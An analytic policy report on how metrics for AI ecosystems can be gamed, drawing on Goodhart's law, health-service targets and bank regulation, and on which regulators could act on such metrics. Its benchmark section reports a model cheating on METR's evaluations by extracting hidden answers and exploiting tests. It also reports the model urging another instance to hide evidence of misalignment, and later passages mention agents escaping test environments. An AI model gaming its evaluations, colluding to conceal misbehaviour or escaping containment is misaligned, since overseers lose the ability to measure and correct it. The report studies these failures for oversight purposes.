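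Someone who cares only about well-being still has a reason to measure influence, because influence protects future well-being. Measuring well-being is also useful to someone who cares only about influence. If people report for years that an AI-run service makes their lives worse, and nothing happens when they try to change it, they probably have less influence than their voting rights suggest.

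## What happens when the metrics become targets

If a regulator fines lenders for shared errors, or a minister promises to raise an index, people will have a reason to improve the number, which is often easier than improving what it is meant to measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar version of *Goodhart's law*: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

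*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For example, requiring more human sign-offs on AI decisions is useless if reviewers approve them without thinking, and harmful if the sign-offs also take up time that reviewers used to spend on difficult cases. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is extremely large. Huge gaps are dangerous even when they are rare, because anyone who pushes the metric hard enough will eventually reach one.

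### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways for the link between a metric and a goal to fail.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from measurement error. If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scores also favors lucky ones. For example, an evaluator of error correction might find that hospitals catch 60% of planted errors on average. If their true rates vary by about 10 percentage points, and a test with 24 planted errors adds about 10 points of noise, a hospital that scores 80% has an expected true rate of 70%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to beat, because statisticians can correct for it. But the correction doesn't reveal which of the top hospitals were lucky.

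In *extremal Goodhart*, optimizing a metric pushes a system outside the range where the metric tracked the goal. Among equally accurate credit models, fewer people are usually refused by every model when the models' errors are less correlated. But if three models each refuse half of all creditworthy applicants at random, they count as three independent models, and 12.5% of those applicants are refused by all three. Three identical models that each wrongly refuse 5% count as only one model, but only 5% are refused by all three. A regulator who measured only diversity would prefer the first group.

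*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. Reviewers who read AI recommendations carefully also spend longer on them, so review time is a reasonable proxy for human influence. If a ministry locks the "approve" button for five minutes, review time rises but nobody has to read anything. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when the regulator understands the system. Someone with a perfect model of the wind will still change it by building many windmills in one place.

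In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the metric exploits it. In a story from colonial India that may be untrue, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A health ministry might reward hospitals that keep working through an announced three-day test without their AI provider. A hospital could hire temporary staff for those three days and be no better prepared for an outage the following week.

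*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" doesn't resemble what Goodhart described. Both points seem fair. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms, and the measurement error in "regressional" cases doesn't make a relationship collapse. The categories are still useful for choosing a remedy, because the other three need no bad intent and penalties for cheating won't prevent them.

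### The cheapest way to game each criterion

Human influence is probably the easiest criterion to fake. If a rule requires a person to approve every AI decision, an institution can have someone click "approve" all day, just as reviewers could, without reading the code, meet the code-review targets that He and colleagues discuss. An auditor can test for this by planting errors among the decisions under review. If the reviewer approves all 30 planted errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than about 10% of such errors. The auditor also has to count how often the reviewer rejects sound decisions, because someone who rejects half of everything at random will catch about half of the planted errors. Experts need time to write convincing errors, and someone has to make sure that none of them takes effect if approved.

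A vendor can game a diversity target by selling one model under three brand names. A regulator can ask which base model and training data each product uses, but vendors may lie or not know. Comparing the products' wrong answers can expose copies, but vendors can disguise them by giving each copy a different role. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, this made the copies' errors less alike. Vendors could also argue for whichever null model makes their products look most independent. So a regulator needs evidence of both provenance and behaviour, and should choose the test questions and the null model before vendors submit anything.

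A company can improve its error-correction figures by not looking for incidents or by classing them as minor. Even when the law requires reporting, someone has to decide what counts as serious. Outsiders who search independently can find some of what is missing, and employees can reveal more if the law protects them. An auditor can also re-examine a random sample of "minor" events. If 4 out of 100 are serious and the company has 5,000 minor events on file, it has probably left about 200 serious incidents out of its count, though a sample that small leaves a range of roughly 50 to 500.

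Resilience scores are easy to game when an organisation knows which stress test is coming. Surprise timing helps little if the scenario is always the same, so the regulator should vary the scenario too, for example by alternating provider outages with planted errors. If a hospital keeps 90% of its work going in the announced scenario and 50% in equally difficult surprise ones, the gap shows roughly how much rehearsal raised its score. Surprise tests disrupt real work, though, and each scenario stops being a surprise once people have talked about it.

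### What happened to AI benchmarks

Metrics for whole ecosystems are too new to have faced much of this pressure, but benchmarks for single models have faced a lot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from public Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, and developers began routinely reporting their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores.

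OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI built the benchmark. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the description left out.

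About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show real progress.

Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Exposure to the answers could therefore have hidden a lack of progress, though this doesn't prove that it caused the rise.

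The two faults distort scores in opposite directions, so no simple correction would work. OpenAI has a stake in a benchmark that ranks its models, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also describes the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and milder signs of exposure.

A newer difficulty is that the system under test can distort the result itself. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored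 such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of them robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

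*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial Goodhart out of its analysis because models at the time weren't powerful enough to manipulate a metric, but it warned that later models might be. METR's findings suggest that some models can now manipulate metrics.

METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it meant OpenAI could detect the problem. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An ecosystem metric that relies on agents' own logs or on AI reviewers could likewise improve either because the agents behave better or because they hide more.

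### Eight minutes to reach a patient

Public health services have used targets for much longer. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) studied a target, adopted by all four UK countries, for ambulances to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Only England included the target in a public rating of zero to three stars, and chief executives whose services received zero stars risked losing their jobs.

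In 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, three English services met the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland stayed below 60% on average, although Scotland and Northern Ireland had later deadlines. The English services improved where the ratings counted most. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and only one English service reached 75% of them within eight minutes in each of those years.

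Some of the improvement was fake. When inspectors plotted response times, they found suspiciously many just under eight minutes and too few just over. Staff in about a third of services had altered the recorded times. The inspectors estimated that even the largest alterations added at most 6%, compared with overall gains of up to 20%, so much of the improvement was probably real.

That estimate doesn't include calls that staff put in the wrong category. Services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had changed a call's urgency after the job to fit the response time. Bevan and Hamblin find these problems of definition more troubling than the altered times. A metric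 based on "serious" AI incidents would depend on the same kind of judgement.

Gaming can also increase after a target has led to real improvements. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals that had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. The real improvements came in the first 18 months. After that, gaming increased as hospitals opened short-stay units, where staff could move patients to stop the six-hour clock. Staff also recorded some patients as having left while they were still in the department.

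One hospital enlarged its denominator by counting patients who went straight to the short-stay unit as emergency patients. By 2012, it recorded 24% of its emergency patients as staying less than 15 minutes. If 50 of 760 other patients stayed too long, the hospital would score 93.4% and miss the target. Adding 240 patients who passed straight through would raise the score to 95%. An AI company could similarly lower its rate of incidents per million agent runs by adding many harmless runs.

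Bank regulation shows what can happen when institutions calculate their own scores. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and lower estimates let them hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) found that these estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans under the older rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The mismatch was worse where banks had more discretion. A regulator who lets AI companies assess their own resilience should therefore compare the results with something the companies have a reason to get right, such as how much backup capacity they buy.

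### Companies, governments and AI systems

Tenbensel and colleagues found that senior managers' strategies explained more of the gaming of hospital targets than front-line workers' motives did, so it would be a mistake to blame gaming mainly on dishonest staff. In one hospital, managers put intense pressure on emergency staff, who had few ways to meet the target without gaming it. In another, managers designed the workarounds themselves.

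Governments can game a metric by changing the standard. Wales missed its 75% ambulance target, lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and missed those targets too. A government responsible for an AI index could similarly lower a threshold or give more weight to whichever measures are improving. It may also control what the public sees. Bevan and Hamblin report that Scotland left large numbers of waiting patients out of its published hospital statistics.

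An AI system's intent is hard to establish and may not matter. METR defines cheating by what a model does, regardless of what goes on inside it. Training models to pass tests may reinforce any trick that passes them, even if the developer doesn't want that. Interactions among many AI systems also create more opportunities for accidents. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that agents can fall into failures of this kind by accident as well as exploit them on purpose.

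Developers may also have exposed models to the benchmark answers unintentionally, because they train on public code and the answers were in it. Fines might deter a vendor from relabelling a model, but they would do little about a test that leaks into training data unnoticed.

### What the defences cost

Using several metrics makes gaming easier to spot. Bevan and Hamblin suggest tracking ambulance times together with how many cardiac-arrest patients regain a pulse. If only the times improve, someone should check them. But they also cite a model in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion. A long list of metrics can also weaken the pressure to improve. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* recounts that England's four-hour target for emergency departments became one of several indicators on a dashboard in 2011.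 According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, England as a whole had missed that target since July 2015. The number of patients had also grown, so the dashboard may not be the cause.

Secret tests prevent the kind of exposure that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, but acknowledges they take a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Rotating the tests limits the damage from leaks, and Tenbensel and colleagues advise adapting targets that show signs of wearing out after two or three years. But when a test changes, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless evaluators run both versions side by side for a while.

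Independent measurers remove the easiest opportunities to cheat. New Zealand's hospitals had no outside audit of their waiting times, and Tenbensel and colleagues consider gaming inevitable under those conditions. But independence is often partial. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Measurers also need someone to act on what they find. Inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but up to three years later its control room was still altering response times, and it altered nearly 700 in 16 months.

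The most direct defence is to use metrics only for diagnosis, with no reward or penalty attached. This removes much of the incentive to improve as well as to cheat. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals in which those with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received a private report or none. They conclude that a system nobody has a reason to game is unlikely to change much.

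*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* notes that once reported results meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell success from gaming. It distinguishes measures good enough to serve as "dials" from imperfect ones that work as "tin openers", which Bevan and Hamblin describe as prompting investigation instead of giving answers. A regulator of an AI ecosystem could attach penalties to the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, provided outsiders run the test. Incident counts and error correlations are easier to distort or misread, so the regulator could use them to decide where to send inspectors.

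## Who could act on these metrics

To attach penalties to a metric, a regulator needs data, a threshold and the legal power to enforce it, but these are usually held by different organisations. For each of the four criteria, we can ask who holds the data, who may demand it, what value would trigger action and what that action could be. The answers are most developed in finance, where supervisors already track how much banks depend on outside suppliers.

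### Banks and their suppliers

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In early 2025 it asked its members how they monitor AI, and received 28 responses. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports the answers and proposes indicators, including these:

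- the share of AI applications that outside suppliers implement
- the number of critical AI services that rest on one supplier or on closely connected ones
- the cost of switching to another AI service, and the time it takes
- the share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI

The richest public data come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which surveyed British financial firms in 2022 and 2024. The share of AI uses that outside suppliers implemented rose from 17% to 33%. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all named suppliers, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material, which is about 5% of all their AI uses.

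A top-three share of 44% is a loose measure of concentration because the effective number of suppliers could be about 5, if one company had nearly all of that 44%, or about 15, if the three were equal and all other suppliers were tiny. The figure also appears to count how often firms name a supplier, not how much they depend on it.

The data are also old. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded collect them every year, and none collects them more often. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose twentyfold in nine months, so an annual survey could miss most of such a change while it was happening.

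Financial authorities know much less about whether firms' AI systems behave alike. The Financial Stability Board says direct indicators, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, aren't available yet. It suggests proxies, such as the number of firms that use each popular pre-trained model. But that proxy measures whether firms share a supplier, and in the leaderboard experiments, models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers.

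Researchers can also use outages to study the whole market. The Board cites a working paper in which Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Such a study doesn't require access to any bank's systems. The finding is evidence that traders rely on ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT leads them to make the same trades.

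### Nineteen critical suppliers

The EU has gone further than surveys. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies keep registers of their IT contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three European financial supervisors collected these registers and used them to identify the suppliers critical to the sector.

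The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 critical ICT third-party providers under DORA in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, alongside data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* gives the criteria as systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration and the range of services. Each provider gets a "Lead Overseer" from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

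This is probably the measure in use that comes closest to an ecosystem metric someone can act on. The supervisors combine contracts that no single bank could see together, apply criteria to the combined data, and place any supplier that meets the criteria under closer oversight. A health ministry could do the same with hospitals' contracts.

The registers have gaps, though. They record contracts, and the Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract. A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers may have nothing to enter, even if fifty other banks use the same model. The Board also considers indirect suppliers, such as the chip makers behind a cloud service, among the hardest dependencies to assess. Even a complete register couldn't show whether three lenders refuse the same people, because it doesn't record lending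 decisions.

### What Brussels can demand from AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide *general-purpose models*, the large models that others build on. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

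The Office starts by asking questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can require documents from a provider, fine it for misleading answers, and run its own evaluation of the model if the answers aren't enough. The Office sent its first requests in late August. Some were about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

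On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. She said the companies do report incidents, but the Commission still lacks the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

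This is a good test of whether anyone can act on a metric, because the legal power exists and companies are filing reports, yet the official in charge still can't state the total. Counting incidents across the whole ecosystem would require every company to detect its own incidents and define them the same way.

The scope of the power is also unclear. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed with the official, the EU's best source of data on such incidents might cover only those after release.

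Individuals have some power too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions tools for complaints and whistle-blowing, and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. An EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that people can complain to the authorities about a breach or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how such apps spread. An authority that asks all the main distributors the same questions at once can learn something about the whole market that it couldn't learn from one company's answer.

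### Promises in the United States

The main national measure in the United States is a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

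The companies and the administration met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

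These controls address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the committee that reviews compliance belongs to the company's own board, and a voluntary accord doesn't give the government a right to see what the auditor finds. It also doesn't set a performance level at which a company would have to stop. An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits of AI developers, but only from 2028.

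Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see failed attempts and dismissed alerts that never reach a public incident report. If the same evaluators worked at both companies, they could test whether the companies' models miss the same errors. That would depend on what the evaluators are allowed to share, and METR's agreement with OpenAI restricted what it could share.

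### Three supervisors and three lenders

Almost all of these powers apply to one company or one model at a time. Suppose the three lenders are in the EU and have each built a credit-scoring system on the same general-purpose model, running on the same cloud, and all three wrongly refuse the same 4% of creditworthy applicants. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems that other companies build. The cloud provider has a Lead Overseer under DORA. The general-purpose model might pass its evaluation, each lender's error rate might look acceptable and the cloud might never go down. All three supervisors could do their jobs properly without anyone noticing that every lender refuses the same applicants.

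Finding it requires matching the lenders' refusals person by person. Credit bureaus may be best placed to do this, because in many countries they already record who applies for loans. A financial supervisor could also ask each lender for its refusals, with each name replaced by a code that is the same across lenders, although privacy law would limit how the supervisor could use them.

Even the matched records would show only who was refused, because nobody observes whether a person without a loan would have repaid it. To estimate how many would have repaid, the lenders would have to lend to a small random sample of the people they had all refused. If 30 out of 100 repaid, about 30% of those refused everywhere were probably creditworthy. The lenders would lose money on the other 70, so a regulator would probably have to require the test or pay for it.

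The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities within a country share more data with one another, which would help with the first of these problems. It also warns that depending on too many suppliers can make a firm's systems harder to manage. A supervisor who found the 4% therefore couldn't simply order every lender to add more models. It might be cheaper and more effective to have a person review anyone whom all three systems refuse.

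### Who could require human participation

Moon and Boudreaux make the most specific policy proposals on human influence. They suggest requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure.

In the committee of five people and two AI systems, where any four votes settle a decision, 10 of the 35 minimal coalitions contain only two people. A regulator could rule these out by requiring that at least three of the four votes come from people. Such a rule is easy to write into an institution's statutes and to check. But people who approve everything would satisfy it too, so the regulator would also have to plant errors to test whether people catch them.

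Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could include the make-up of coalitions in its work on AI risk, alongside reliability and security. NIST develops standards but can't fine anyone, so its measure would bind an institution only if a law, a regulator or a government contract required it. An electricity regulator could probably make human participation a condition of a grid operator's licence. It is harder to see who would enforce a minimum for the armed forces, since the government would be policing itself. A legislature could refuse to fund systems that fall below the minimum, provided it was allowed to know how they make decisions.

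The same report recommends that organisations benchmark reversibility, which depends on keeping skilled people, institutional knowledge and forums for deliberation. A national audit office could check this in public bodies. If it required tax offices to be able to take back their casework within three months, the office with 10 remaining caseworkers would fail, because it needs nine months, and the one with 30 would pass. A legislature could then withhold money for further automation until the first office had trained more staff. Private companies would resist such a requirement, because idle expertise is expensive and many of them automate to stop paying for it.

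Regulators could also test whether an AI system's decisions change when people's preferences do. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a small number of people make many of the important design choices in AI, and think criteria from social choice theory could become audit metrics for regulators. The AI Office might be able to use its power to evaluate models to run a test like this on a general-purpose model, but a national authority would normally be responsible for a city's system for choosing waste-plant sites.

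### The four criteria side by side

The right action is least certain for resilience outside finance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. A health ministry might therefore learn that most of its hospitals depend on one AI provider but not know which remedy works. Stress tests and deliberate outages would help it find out before making a remedy compulsory.

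The table sets out the position in December 2026:

| Criterion | Who holds the data | Who may demand it | What would trigger action | What action is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence | Institutions hold voting rules and override records; AI companies hold usage logs | Legislatures, audit offices and sector regulators, each for the bodies they oversee | No agreed threshold; Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum human participation | Require people's agreement; require staff to practise taking work back |
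| Collective error correction | AI companies and the organisations their systems harm | In the EU, the AI Office for general-purpose models | A serious incident triggers a report; no agreed limit on the total across companies | Information requests, model evaluations, fines, limits on access, complaints and lawsuits |
| Diversity | Lenders, employers and software vendors each hold a part | Financial supervisors can collect supplier contracts; nobody clearly has the task of matching decisions | Criteria for critical suppliers in EU finance; none for shared errors | Oversee the supplier; review people whom every system refuses |
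| Resilience | Financial firms, cloud providers and AI companies | Financial supervisors; elsewhere it depends on the sector | Criteria for critical suppliers in EU finance; elsewhere few or none | Oversee the supplier; require exercises and a backup |

Most of the gaps are in the column on triggers. Authorities could fill some of them without new laws. For example, a supervisor that already collects supplier contracts can announce what level of concentration would lead it to act. Matching decisions across companies would more often require new legal powers.

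### When nobody wants to move first

Even with data, thresholds and powers in place, a company might not respond to a bad reading because competitors could take its customers while it held back. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen calls global competition tough and sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they haven't tested enough. Governments face a similar problem if they fear that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad.

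Companies sometimes act alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. But a metric for the whole ecosystem doesn't identify any one company as responsible. If the share of people whom every lender refuses rises from 2% to 4%, each lender can truthfully say that its own error rate hasn't changed.

Whether a shared metric would help depends on what the companies would gain by not cooperating. Suppose two AI companies see that serious incidents across the industry have doubled, and each could delay its next release by three months. A company that delays alone loses €100 million as customers leave. If both delay, each loses €20 million in sales but avoids €50 million in expected damage from further incidents, so each is €30 million better off than if neither did.

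If a company could gain only €10 million by releasing while its rival waits, both would prefer to wait, as long as each trusts the other to do so. The obstacle is then uncertainty, which could be removed by a metric that both accept and a threshold agreed beforehand. If the gain from releasing alone is €80 million, each company will want to break the agreement even if it fully trusts the metric. A fine of more than €50 million would make waiting worthwhile for a company that expects its rival to wait. Only a fine above €100 million would make waiting worthwhile whatever the rival does.

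The metric is still useful in the second case, because a regulator needs agreed evidence before it can justify a fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €100 million for any company with a turnover above about €3.3 billion. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the AI Act, and releasing a model while incidents are rising across the industry isn't in itself a breach.

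There are early signs that companies will act together on measures that cost them little. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, and six competitors accepted the same dates under the White House accord. Neither commitment has yet required anyone to give up revenue. Amodei's essay also calls for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, which would cost far more. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to approve or impose the arrangement.

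When lending in a country grows unusually fast compared with its economy, many financial authorities can require every bank to hold extra capital against its loans there. The requirement can apply even if no bank has done anything wrong, and because it covers all of them, complying doesn't put a bank at much of a disadvantage. An AI regulator could similarly require all developers to add human reviewers or delay releases when incidents pass a set level. It would need authority over all the main developers. The EU's AI Office has that authority only for models that reach the EU market.
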